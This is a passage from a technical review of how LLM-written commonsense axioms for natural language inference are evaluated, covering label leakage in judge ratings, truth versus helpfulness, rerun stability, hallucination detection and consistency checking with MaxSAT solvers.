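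The first three columns of results are the team's. The last is an estimate, based on the team's accuracy for each label, of the results under a much cruder rule that uses the axiom, regardless of its quality, unless the gold label is neutral.

| Model and dataset | No axioms | All axioms | Well-rated axioms | Axioms unless neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, SNLI | 69.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% | about 74% |
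| gpt-oss-120b, SNLI | 76.8% | 79.2% | 85.3% | about 86% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ANLI | 63.3% | 63.8% | 67.1% | about 69% |
| gpt-oss-120b, ANLI | 68.6% | 66.8% | 73.5% | about 78% |

Selective use of axioms raised accuracy by 3.87 to 8.5 percentage points over using none. A cruder rule, which uses the gold label and doesn't require anyone to read the axioms, did slightly better in three cases and clearly better in the fourth. Knowing the gold label is therefore enough to produce gains of this size, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the quality of the axioms.

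The results for Llama on SNLI suggest that the ratings partly signaled the label. On neutral pairs, accuracy was 57.0% with selective use and 57.1% with no axioms, so the system was mostly ignoring the axioms. On contradictions, accuracy with selective use was 64.5%, close to the 65.6% from always using them.

Outside a benchmark, nobody has the gold label, since that is what the system is trying to find. The gains should therefore be read as an upper bound on what the same judge could achieve without the label. Jayaweera and colleagues acknowledge this problem, describing the ratings as an approximation of an oracle and saying that such signals are typically unavailable in real-world settings. Vera's filter, which did not have access to the right answers, added about three points on commonsense questions, though with different models and problems.

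### Do truth and helpfulness go together?

A defender of the metric can reply that true statements usually help and false ones usually don't, so a rating of one is a fair guide to the other. The best support for this is *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), whose lead author, Jiacheng Liu, later led the work on Vera. In that study, GPT-3 wrote up to 20 background statements for each question. A second model answered the question with each statement in turn, and the system kept the answer in which that model was most confident.

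Two experts then rated statements that had changed an answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, without knowing which. They made four separate judgments:

- **Grammaticality:** whether the statement is grammatical, or at least understandable.
- **Relevance:** whether it shares a topic or an important concept with the question.
- **Factuality:** whether it is mostly correct. Rare exceptions are allowed, so "A human hand has four fingers and a thumb" passes.
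- **Helpfulness:** whether it supports the right answer (helpful), works against it (harmful) or does neither (neutral).

The experts found 83% of the statements factual, 72% helpful and 13% harmful. Of the helpful statements that had corrected an answer, 95% were factual. Of the harmful statements that had made a correct answer wrong, 86% were not factual.

Of the sampled statements, 83% were factual and 72% were helpful, so at least 11% were factual but not helpful. The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest, because the sample contained at most 100 statements and left out every statement that hadn't changed an answer, a group that would include many true but unhelpful ones. True axioms also cause the most errors when the correct answer is "neutral", and these questions had no option like that.

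Two years later, *Beyond Factuality* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy made surprisingly little difference. The paper introduced CONNER, a set of automatic measures that score both the qualities of background knowledge and its effect on the final answer. It compared passages that a search system retrieved from Wikipedia with passages that models wrote.

On one set of factual questions, evidence supported 97.8% of the retrieved knowledge and 83.6% of what ChatGPT generated. But answers based on ChatGPT's passages were right more often (scoring 43.4% against 36.9%), apparently because its passages were more relevant. Across the models' passages on two tasks, factuality correlated only weakly with the two measures of usefulness, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.24.

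A false axiom can still do harm. A passage can contain a mistake in a detail that doesn't affect the answer. Asked who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", LLaMA called the bandleader Benny Goodman a singer but named the right songwriter, and the final answer was correct. FLAN-T5 named the wrong songwriter, and the final answer was wrong. An axiom is a single sentence with few unneeded details, so a mistake in it is much more likely to affect the answer. CONNER's finding about relevance applies to axioms more directly, because a true axiom doesn't help if it is irrelevant to the problem.

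Both studies are dated, since they tested models such as GPT-3 and the first LLaMA, which are far behind current ones. Recent work mostly shows truth and usefulness diverging.

The most precise evidence comes from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), which had 20 models explain why a system of fixed rules had denied a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much money and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified them. A model's explanation mentioned only the money. This was true, but a family that acted on it would have been denied again because of the home.

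Because the rules are exact, Arunkumar V could calculate whether acting on an explanation might change the decision. When a denial had only one reason, an explanation's correctness predicted its usefulness at 0.93 for smaller open models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a denial had several reasons, the score was 0.49 across all the models. Model judges asked whether the reasons were correct approved nearly every explanation, but a strong judge asked whether acting on the explanation would work could identify the failures.

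Similarly, a true axiom can probably complete an inference that lacks one piece of background knowledge, but it may still leave a gap in an inference that lacks two. For example, the axiom that a person who has just been shot is in pain needs a second axiom linking pain to grinning. ANLI's longer passages probably need more than one axiom more often than SNLI's captions do.

Recent studies of written reasoning show the opposite mismatch, in which false or invalid statements accompany right answers. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained on school math problems wrote invalid reasoning for 0.5% of its correct answers to problems with 15 operations, and for 31.6% at 23 operations. Writing out the reasoning still made the model more accurate on unfamiliar problems. *GRACE* (2026) reports that when a model's reasoning contained a step unfaithful to the source text, the final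 answer was still right 49.5% of the time. Sometimes the model had substituted its own knowledge, which happened to fit, and sometimes it corrected itself later.

Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and trained models on reasoning unrelated to the problems it accompanied. These models performed about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. None of these studies tested axioms, and a right answer after a false step doesn't prove that the step helped. But the studies give reason not to assume that text is true just because it improves a model's answers.

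### Rating truth and helpfulness separately

The simplest remedy is to judge truth and relevance separately. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) does this for the facts that a reasoning problem requires. It uses one prompt to have a model search the web and decide whether a statement is true, and another to have a model rate the statement's relevance from 1 to 5.

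Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee good answers. When people reviewed 100 statements that the fact-checking model had called false, they agreed with it on only 33. They attributed most of the other 67 verdicts to ambiguous facts, excessive strictness or gaps in the model's knowledge.

A judge deciding whether an axiom is true should see only the axiom. That way, the gold label can't sway the judge, and an explanation that makes no sense without the caption would be obvious.

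Jayaweera and colleagues might be able to measure helpfulness without a judge. They already have each model's answers with and without an axiom, so they could count how often an axiom corrected an answer, made a correct one wrong, or made no difference. These counts would not show which axioms supported an answer the model already had right. Combined with the truth ratings, they would still show how many axioms were true and misleading, like the one about mothers, and how many were false.

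## Whether a model repeats the same axiom

A language model usually generates each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different axiom on every run. A good rating for one axiom is then weak evidence that the next one is good. In July 2025, Jayaweera and colleagues therefore also measured stability, which is how often Llama-3.1-70B wrote an equivalent axiom when they repeated the prompt.

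Stability measures how much a model's answers agree across repeated runs of the same prompt. Self-consistency, a technique for getting better answers, also uses repeated runs but keeps only the most common answer. A vote of three to two therefore produces the same output as a vote of five to zero, although the second is more stable.

### Multiple choice and reruns

The measure comes from factual questions. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *Large Language Models as Reliable Knowledge Bases?*, another version of the study that introduced the net correct rate (NCR), tested whether a model would stand by its own answer:

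1. Ask the model a question, such as the name of the first cloned sheep, and record its answer.
2. Have GPT-3.5 write 20 similar but different answers. For "Dolly", these might include "Polly" and "Molly".
3. Build 20 multiple-choice questions, each offering the model's own answer, three of the alternatives and "unsure".
4. Count how often the model chooses its own answer.

A model that chooses its own answer 17 times out of 20 gets a stability of 0.85, while choosing at random would average 0.2. The team had the models always give their most probable answer, so repeating the question would have shown very little.

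This test would be hard to use for axioms. If the model's own axiom is that a person who has just been shot is in pain, a similar alternative might be that the person is frightened. Both are true, so switching from one to the other wouldn't be a sign of confusion.

Jayaweera and colleagues ran the axiom prompt five times instead and compared the last four axioms with the first. For each comparison, Claude saw the premise, the hypothesis and two axioms, and rated how similar in meaning the axioms were from 1 to 10. Unlike the prompt for rating helpfulness, this one did not include the gold label. A rating of 8 or more counted as a match:

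stability = number of matches / 4

The team does not report the temperature it used, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Almost any model will repeat itself if the temperature is low enough, so the team's stability scores are hard to compare with anyone else's.

### Using the first run as the yardstick

Suppose the five runs produce axiom A once and then axiom B four times. None of the last four axioms matches the first, so the stability score is 0, even though four of the five runs agree. Comparing every pair of axioms instead would give a score of 0.6, because six of the ten pairs match.

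| Axioms in order | Compared with the first | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, A | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, B, B, B | 0 | 0.6 |
| B, A, B, B, B | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| A, A, A, B, B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows contain the same axioms in a different order, but one scores 0 and the other 0.75.

This is less of a problem when scores are averaged over a large dataset. With one A and four Bs, A comes first a fifth of the time, so the average score over all orders is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the same as from comparing every pair of runs. The two averages match for any mixture of axioms, as long as the runs are in random order and the judge's rating of two axioms doesn't depend on which comes first. An average over 2,000 pairs of texts should therefore be about right, but the score for a single pair of texts is too unreliable to use for deciding which axioms to keep.

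Comparing all pairs would have taken 40,000 ratings for the 4,000 problems in the two datasets, instead of 16,000.

### Different axioms that are both true

A factual question usually has one right answer, so a model that knows the answer should give it every time, but a natural language inference problem can have several good axioms. If a model knows three equally good axioms and picks one at random on each run, a later run will match the first only a third of the time. Its expected stability is then 0.33, even though none of its axioms is false.

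Some of this variation matters to a user. For the man playing guitar on stage, who may or may not be playing for cash, a model could write that performers often earn money or that many amateurs play for free. Both are true, but the first leads the reader toward entailment and the second toward neutral. But for the grinning woman, an axiom about pain and one about distress lead to the same answer. The stability score counts both cases as failures to repeat.

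### Nearly identical sentences with opposite meanings

A judge could also make the opposite error and count a contradiction as a repetition. "A person standing outside a building is not inside it" and "A person standing outside a building is inside it" differ by one word. Claude's instructions asked about similarity of meaning, but "similar" is vague here, since the two sentences have the same subject and make claims about the same thing. A judge could therefore rate them 8, which would count as a repetition. Nobody has published a test of how often this happens with axioms.

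Measures based on shared words would fail here. One common measure divides the number of distinct words that two sentences share by the number that appear in either. For the building sentences, this is 8/9, or about 0.89.

A stricter test is whether each sentence implies the other. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) describes a method that groups two answers together only if a natural language inference model finds that each entails the other. The two sentences about the building would fail this test, assuming the model handles "not" correctly.

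The test could be too strict in other cases. It would count two axioms as different if one was just more general than the other, even if both served the same purpose in the problem. For example, "A badly injured person is in pain" implies that a person who has just been shot and badly injured is in pain, but the reverse doesn't hold.

### Combining stability with the correct rate

Zheng and colleagues combined stability with the shares of correct and wrong answers, CR and WR, in the net consistently correct rate (NCCR):

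NCCR = CR × stability of correct answers − WR × stability of wrong answers

The formula is simpler than it looks. CR is the number of correct answers divided by the total, *N*, and the stability of correct answers is the sum of their stability scores divided by the number of correct answers. That number cancels when the two are multiplied. The same happens for wrong answers, which leaves:

NCCR = (sum of stability scores of correct answers − sum of stability scores of wrong answers) / *N*

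Each correct answer adds its stability score, and each wrong answer subtracts its own. Like NCR, NCCR runs from −1 to 1.

For Llama's axioms on SNLI, Jayaweera and colleagues published a stability of 0.7328 for correct axioms and 0.7017 for wrong ones. With the correct rate of 0.6995, this gives:

NCCR = 0.6995 × 0.7328 − 0.3005 × 0.7017 = 0.3017

If both stabilities had the same value *s*, NCCR would be *s* × NCR. Here they are both close to 0.75, so NCCR is roughly 0.75 times the NCR of 0.399 and adds almost no information.

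The arithmetic is right, but the two stability figures are doubtful. The team also published separate results for entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs. Their weighted averages are about 0.882 for correct axioms and 0.773 for wrong ones, which would make the NCCR about 0.385. The published totals match the separate results for the ANLI axioms and, on both datasets, for the explanations given with the model's direct answers. At least one set of SNLI figures must therefore contain a mistake, and readers can't tell which.

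The team also concluded that axioms were more stable than those explanations for most of the three labels on SNLI. This conclusion rests on the separate results for each label, so it could be affected by a mistake in those results but not by one in the totals.

Later versions of the study dropped stability and NCCR, and the current one uses its five runs only for averaging.

### Should wrong answers vary?

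Zheng and colleagues based NCCR on the unusual idea that a model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. They reason that a model that learned a fact in training will put most of its probability on one answer, while a model that didn't will spread its probability over many. They consider it unrealistic to expect a probabilistic model never to change its answer, and suggest monitoring its behavior instead.

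Rerunning a prompt can help detect guessing only if the model's answers vary. Suppose a model writes in one run that women in green headscarves are young, and in the next that they are married. Anyone who reads both will suspect that it is guessing. If it writes that they are young every time, rerunning the prompt won't raise that suspicion.

Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave the same wrong answer in all ten runs for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. To try to make models vary their wrong answers, they trained them on several differently worded versions of each correct answer. A model that knows an answer can reword it without changing its meaning, and they hoped that a model that doesn't know the answer would start to vary the meaning too.

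The experiments used three models and three sets of questions, and measured how well disagreement between runs separated wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUROC over the nine combinations rose from 0.712 without extra training to 0.761 with the full method. Ordinary training on one answer per question reached 0.736, so about half of the gain came from teaching the models to vary their wording.

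The trouble with building this idea into a score is that a model can improve without making fewer mistakes. If Llama's wrong axioms had a stability of 0.2 instead of 0.7017, its NCCR would be:

0.6995 × 0.7328 − 0.3005 × 0.2 = 0.4525

It would still write the same number of wrong axioms. To reach the same NCCR with its original stabilities, the model would have to raise its correct rate from 70% to about 80%, which means writing roughly a third fewer wrong axioms.

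NCCR can be positive even for a model that is wrong more often than right. Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama 1 7B answered 35.7% of the factual questions correctly and 43.9% wrongly, so its NCR was −0.083. It chose its own answer again 37% of the time when it had been right and 25% when it had been wrong, which made its NCCR 0.024. Readers can't tell from that score alone that the model got more answers wrong than right, or that it usually didn't choose the same answer again.

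Errors that vary between runs are also worse than repeated ones for anyone building a collection of knowledge. Suppose someone runs a prompt five times for each of 2,000 problems and stores each distinct axiom. For 1,400 of the problems, the model writes the same true axiom on every run. For the other 600, it always writes a false one. If it repeats the same false axiom for each problem, the collection contains 1,400 true statements and 600 false ones, so 30% are false. If it writes a different false axiom on every run, the collection contains 3,000 false statements, and 68% are false.

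A defender of NCCR could answer that a careful builder would store only axioms that recur, which would remove every false axiom except the stable ones. This is a good reply if someone actually reruns the prompts and filters the results, though the filter would also remove true axioms that the model happened not to repeat. A person who runs the prompt once gets a false axiom 30% of the time, whether or not that axiom would recur.

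The two stability scores are more useful when researchers report them separately alongside CR and WR. Readers can then decide whether varied errors are an advantage.

### Does repetition make an axiom more likely to be true?

Across 26 models, Zheng and colleagues found that those with more stable correct answers also tended to have more stable wrong ones. The correlation was 0.81 when the prompts contained no worked examples, 0.78 with four examples, and 0.51 when two of the four had the answer "unsure". Larger models were more stable on both correct and wrong answers, and the usual training that turns a model into an assistant made no clear difference.

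This is bad news for anyone who wants to choose a model by its stability, but it doesn't mean that stability is uninformative within one model. In the test without worked examples, all 26 models were more stable on questions they had answered correctly than on those they had answered wrongly, with gaps of between 8 and 40 percentage points. (These gaps are for questions about facts that the models had probably met in training. The wrong-answer score in the correlation also includes questions that no model could have known the answer to.)

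| Model | Stability when right | Stability when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 94% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 62% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 89% | 53% |
| Gemma-Instruct 7B | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 1 7B | 37% | 25% |

A single stability cutoff for all models would work badly. In Llama 3 Instruct 70B, a stability of 80% is close to the average for wrong answers, so it would suggest that an answer may be wrong. In Llama 1 7B, 80% would be unusually high even for a right answer.

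For axioms, the published figures suggest that repetition is a very weak clue. Before any rerun, one of Llama's SNLI axioms has a 70.0% chance of being labeled correct. If a second run matches it, the chance becomes:

(0.6995 × 0.7328) / (0.6995 × 0.7328 + 0.3005 × 0.7017) = 70.9%

Using the separate results for the three labels instead gives 72.6%. By the same calculation, the chance that an answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo is correct rises from 67% to 74% if the model chooses it again in one multiple-choice question. The comparison is rough because the two tests are very different. An axiom also had to be helpful, in Claude's judgment, to count as "correct", so we can't tell directly from these figures whether repeated axioms are more often true.

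### Detecting errors by sampling

Many studies use disagreement between runs to detect false answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known method. Semantic entropy measures how spread out a model's answers are after grouping them by meaning, so "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" count as one outcome.

If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then

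semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum covers all the groups. Li and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of Canada. If a model answers "Toronto" twice, "Montreal" once and "Vancouver" once, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is 1.5. If it gives the same answer every time, right or wrong, the entropy is 0. Axiom A followed by four Bs has an entropy of 0.72 in any order, so semantic entropy doesn't depend on which run came first.

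Farquhar and colleagues offer the method only for what they call confabulations, which are false answers that are also arbitrary, meaning the model could as easily have said something else. A falsehood that a model learned in training is not arbitrary, and the model may repeat it every time.

Such errors are common. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four fairly small models factual questions three times each and looked at the questions a model got wrong every time. They called an error a "ghost" if at least two of the three answers agreed and "flickering" if all three differed. For example, one model answered all three times that the footballer Masahito Noto plays baseball, which is a ghost.

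Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of the errors by Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the dataset. Disagreement between the three answers was useless for detecting ghosts, scoring 0.34 to 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but it scored 0.80 to 0.96 for flickering errors.

Darshan and colleagues point out that the contrast is partly built into the definitions, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. When they instead measured variation in the wording or meaning of the full responses, flickering errors were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The gap fell from 0.35 to 0.46 with agreement to 0.13 to 0.29 with wording and 0.08 to 0.26 with meaning.

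Rerunning a second model may expose some errors that the first model repeats. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, got the same 347 questions wrong. LLaDA repeated its answers to 248 of them, but Dream's answers to 181 of those 248 varied. Rerunning Dream would have given a warning about those 181 questions that rerunning LLaDA alone would not. Both models repeated their answers to the other 67.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) also describes this limitation. It calls repeated errors "stubborn" and notes that methods based on disagreement misclassify them as facts.

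In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared several families of detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and found that none was best on every benchmark. Checking against evidence did well when reference information was available, but such information rarely exists for an axiom.

Repeated sampling is probably worst at catching false axioms that are popular misconceptions. A model trained on thousands of repetitions of "lightning never strikes the same place twice" is likely to repeat it. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes that sampling may miss a falsehood that appears in every sample, and that running the prompt more often would not help.

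### Changing the context instead of repeating the prompt

A model may repeat an answer only because the prompt is the same each time. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, therefore add an irrelevant sentence on a related topic before the question and check whether the answers change. For example, they put a sentence about tourists visiting an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace.

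They call the resulting score cross-contextual consistency, or C3:

C3 = 1 − distance between the original answers and the answers with added sentences

The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and compares two sets of 30 answers, one from the original prompt and one from the altered prompts. A model that answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time under both conditions has low stability but a high C3, because the added sentences made no difference.

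The table shows AUROC scores, averaged over 16 models, for how well C3 and two alternatives separated right from wrong answers. Self-consistency here measures confidence by how much repeated runs agree.

| Benchmark | C3 | Self-consistency | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.542 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.532 |
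| High school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.496 |

CommonsenseQA is the closest of these to axioms, and C3's advantage over simple repetition is largest there. But a score of 0.722 means a wrong answer looks at least as trustworthy as a right one in more than a quarter of comparisons. On the statistics questions, neither method did much better than guessing.

Wu and colleagues warn that a model can be "consistent and still wrong". They also found questions that models answered wrongly whatever the context, including a noticeable group in statistics, and suggest that these reflect misconceptions the models share. Some of the apparent errors could instead be mistakes in the answer key, which C3 cannot detect.

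C3 became more informative as models got larger within the Llama and Mistral families. This is encouraging because most current models are far more capable than those in the 2024 study of factual questions. Nobody has tested C3 on axioms, though, and doing so would be expensive, because sixty runs for each of the 4,000 problems would produce 240,000 axioms, compared with 20,000 for five runs. The added sentences would also have to be chosen carefully, because a model might treat a remark about tourists as part of the scene in the caption and write an axiom about it.

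## Whether the axioms can all be true together

A model can write the same axiom on every run and still contradict it in an axiom it writes for another problem. Finding such conflicts requires comparing axioms with each other, which Jayaweera and colleagues did not report doing. Most methods for this comparison come from work on question answering and formal logic.

### Pairs and whole sets

A set of statements is pairwise consistent if any two of them can be true together. It is jointly consistent if all of them can. Joint consistency is harder to achieve, as these axioms show:

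- Sleepers do not talk.
- Whoever answers a question is talking.
- Some people answer questions while asleep.

Any two of the three axioms can be true together. If sleepers do not talk and answering is a kind of talking, then sleepers never answer questions. If sleepers do not talk but some of them answer questions, they must answer another way, such as by nodding. If answering is a kind of talking and some sleepers answer questions, then some sleepers talk.

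The three axioms cannot all be true together. Someone who answers a question while asleep would have to be both talking, because anyone who answers a question is talking, and not talking, because sleepers do not talk.

Most people would reject the axiom about sleepers, since some people talk in their sleep. The axiom about answering is doubtful too, because a nod can be an answer.

The number of statements needed for a contradiction also depends on how much the checker already knows. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) gives an example that amounts to this consistent set: if a couple strolls down a street holding hands, the two are walking together; no couple is walking together; no couple is strolling down a street holding hands. Replacing the third statement with "a couple is strolling down a street holding hands" makes the set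 contradictory. A logic program that treats each clause as an arbitrary symbol needs all three statements to derive the contradiction, but an English reader needs only the last two, because the reader already knows that people who stroll hand in hand are walking together.

### Counting contradictions

The easiest automatic check uses a natural language inference model. It takes one axiom as the premise and another as the hypothesis, and the researcher records whether the answer is "contradiction". For *n* axioms,

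contradiction rate = number of flagged pairs / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The answer may change when the two axioms swap places, so a careful researcher would run each pair both ways.

Models trained on SNLI are not ideal for finding contradictions between axioms. SNLI's annotators assumed that both captions in a pair described the same scene, so in SNLI "a woman is asleep" contradicts "a woman is running". Axioms are general, and two of them usually concern different people. "Some musicians play for money" and "some musicians play for free" are both true, but a model trained on single-scene pairs could label them a contradiction.

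Looking for the word "not" would be a worse way to find contradictions. *I'm Not Mad*, a study of everyday contradictions, points out that "I'm mad at you" conflicts with "I'm happy" as well as with "I'm not mad at you". Negating a statement also doesn't negate everything it implies. Being mad implies being unhappy about something, but someone who isn't mad may still be unhappy.

Even with a perfect checker, the share of pairs that contradict each other can mislead. If one of 2,000 axioms contradicts all the others, and the rest are consistent, there are 1,999 contradictory pairs. That is 0.1% of all pairs, and deleting one axiom fixes the set. If the 2,000 axioms instead form 1,000 separate pairs, each with its own contradiction, the rate is only 0.05%, but fixing the set takes 1,000 deletions. The smallest number of axioms that must be deleted to make a set consistent is a better measure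 of how inconsistent it is.

### Choosing what to give up

Minimal inconsistent subsets help to find that number. Each is a group of statements that contradict each other but become consistent if any one is removed. The three axioms about sleepers form such a group. If the model also writes "Some people talk in their sleep", that sentence and "Sleepers do not talk" form another. Making the axioms consistent requires deleting at least one member of every group. "Sleepers do not talk" belongs to both, so deleting it is enough, while keeping it would mean deleting two other axioms.

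Counting deletions treats all axioms as equally trustworthy. Weighted maximum satisfiability, or weighted MaxSAT, gives each axiom a weight based on how much the researcher trusts it. A program called a solver then finds the axioms with the least total weight that can be removed to make the rest consistent. The weights below are invented.

| Axiom | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepers do not talk. | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
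| Whoever answers a question is talking. | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Some people answer questions while asleep. | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Some people talk in their sleep. | not in the set | not in the set | 0.7 |
| **Cheapest repair** | Drop "Sleepers do not talk" (0.6) | Drop "Some people answer questions while asleep" (0.5) | Drop "Sleepers do not talk" (0.9) |

In case B, the false axiom has the highest weight, so the solver keeps it and drops a true one. Case C has the same weights and one more true axiom. Keeping the false axiom, "Sleepers do not talk", would now mean dropping axioms with a total weight of 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, which is more than its own weight of 0.9. Enough related true statements can therefore make the solver drop a false one that has a high weight.

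A solver processes symbols without using the meaning of a word such as "sleeping". Someone therefore has to supply the constraint that these particular axioms cannot all be true, and the solver cannot detect a contradiction that no constraint describes.

### A belief graph, step by step

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, had a language model write the constraints itself. They say that a model "believes" a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true. Their system, REFLEX, builds a belief graph, which is a network of statements and the rules that connect them. For a multiple-choice question, it works roughly like this:

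1. Turn each answer option into a statement, such as "Heating ice will leave a puddle."
2. Have the model write sentences that would together imply that statement. Here they were that heating ice will cause the ice to melt, and that melting will result in a puddle. These sentences and the statement they support make up a rule.
3. Repeat this for each new sentence, up to a fixed depth.
4. Ask the model whether each statement is true and whether each rule holds, and record its confidence.
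5. Add the negation of every statement, with a constraint that exactly one of the two should be true. Also require at least one answer option to be true, and preferably only one.
6. Have a MaxSAT solver label every statement true or false at the lowest total cost. Overruling one of the model's labels costs as much as the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule costs the confidence in that rule.
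7. Discard the broken rules and read off the answer.

The model initially labeled the statement about the puddle false, although it accepted both supporting sentences and the rule that connects them. Relabeling the statement as true was the repair with the lowest penalty, and it gave the right answer.

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on 1,623 questions from three datasets, using an 11-billion-parameter model called Entailer. The graphs averaged more than 350 nodes per question. They took the rules whose premises the system labeled true and measured consistency as the share whose conclusion it also labeled true.

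| Dataset | Consistency, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

The repair removed between two thirds and three quarters of the violations, but accuracy hardly changed. This is the study's most important result for anyone hoping to use consistency as a stand-in for truth. The measure also has a loophole. It counts a rule only if the system accepts the rule's premises, so a system that rejected nearly everything would have very few rules left to violate.

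Much of the inconsistency was between statements and their negations. When the team removed the constraints between them, consistency on a development set fell from 96.1% to 90.4%. Removing the rules that the model had written lowered it only to 93.8%.

The team also examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked a needed rule. For example, REFLEX concluded that a human cannot survive the loss of a lung, because the graph didn't include the fact that people have two. In about another 30%, REFLEX kept a false belief because the model had high confidence in it or the evidence against it was weak. About 10% involved bad rules, such as one that inferred from "some animals catch their prey with trickery" that spiders do.

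Earlier systems used MaxSAT in simpler ways. BeliefBank (2021) needed people to write the constraints, and ConCoRD (2022) took them from an inference model but did not add new statements. Kassner and colleagues suggested keeping one graph across many questions, which is close to what checking 2,000 axioms would require.

ARGOS, the 2026 system that adds commonsense rules to a logic solver, has no step for repairing conflicts between rules, because Cotnareanu and colleagues assume that none arise. It accepts a new rule when the model scores it above 0.3 for both common sense and relevance. The model is given no context when it judges whether a rule is common sense, so two rules that contradict each other could both pass.

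### The cost of comparing everything

REFLEX checks one question at a time, but a collection of 2,000 axioms contains 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 pairs. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs would report about 19,990 false contradictions.

If the collection also contained 100 real contradictions and the checker flagged 90 of them, fewer than one in 200 flagged pairs would be real contradictions. Reviewing every flagged pair at one a minute would take a person about 335 hours. For half the flagged pairs to be real contradictions, the checker could wrongly flag only about one in 22,000 harmless pairs.

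Checking every group of three or more axioms would take too long. A set of 2,000 axioms contains about 1.33 billion groups of three. At 1,000 checks per second, checking all the pairs would take 33 minutes, and checking all the groups of three would take more than 15 days.

Researchers therefore have to choose which pairs of axioms to compare. If they compare each axiom only with the 20 most similar ones, there are at most 40,000 pairs and, at the same error rate, 400 false alarms. The error rate would probably rise, though, because similar sentences are harder to tell apart. The method can also miss conflicts between axioms that share few words, such as "Lions are harmless to people" and "Nobody would survive an hour in a big cat's cage."

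Grouping axioms by subject is another option. Cotnareanu and colleagues treat two formulas as related if they mention the same entity, and their system starts with the facts with the most such connections. Axioms rarely name individuals, but someone could group them by kind, with all the axioms about birds together. An axiom about penguins would have to go in that group too, so the grouping requires knowing that penguins are birds.

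A second model could recheck only the flagged pairs. If it also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first checker's, about 200 false contradictions would remain. But different models often make mistakes on the same wording, so the real number would probably be higher.

Researchers who only want to answer inference problems can avoid many more comparisons by checking only axioms for the same problem against each other. A conflict between axioms for two unrelated photos affects neither answer, but it matters when someone stores the axioms as a knowledge base or gives them all to a solver.

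### Scoring a whole set

Some recent methods evaluate the whole set directly. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* calls a set inconsistent if any group of two or more statements within it is logically inconsistent. This definition covers conflicts among any number of statements, including the one about sleepers. But a single conflict among 2,000 axioms makes the whole set inconsistent, so a yes-or-no verdict is of little use for a large collection. A researcher also needs to know how inconsistent the collection is.

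Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured whether a model's answers about the order of items can all be true together in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They took sets of 20 dated items and asked 12 models which of two items came first, covering each pair in both orders, for 380 questions per set. If a model's answers are consistent, all the items fit on one timeline. If it puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no timeline fits all three answers, even though any two of them are compatible.

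The inconsistency score is the number of arrows that point backward, divided by the number of pairs of items. Finding the best possible timeline is computationally very hard, so the team used an approximate one, and the true inconsistency may be lower than the score. These are the results for five of the models, using the team's names for the sets:

| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
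| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% |

GPT-4o's 4.2% corresponds to 8 backward answers out of 380. GPT-4o was perfectly consistent about the positions of 20 US cities, but no model was consistent on every task. Large models can also be inconsistent, as the large Qwen3 model was.

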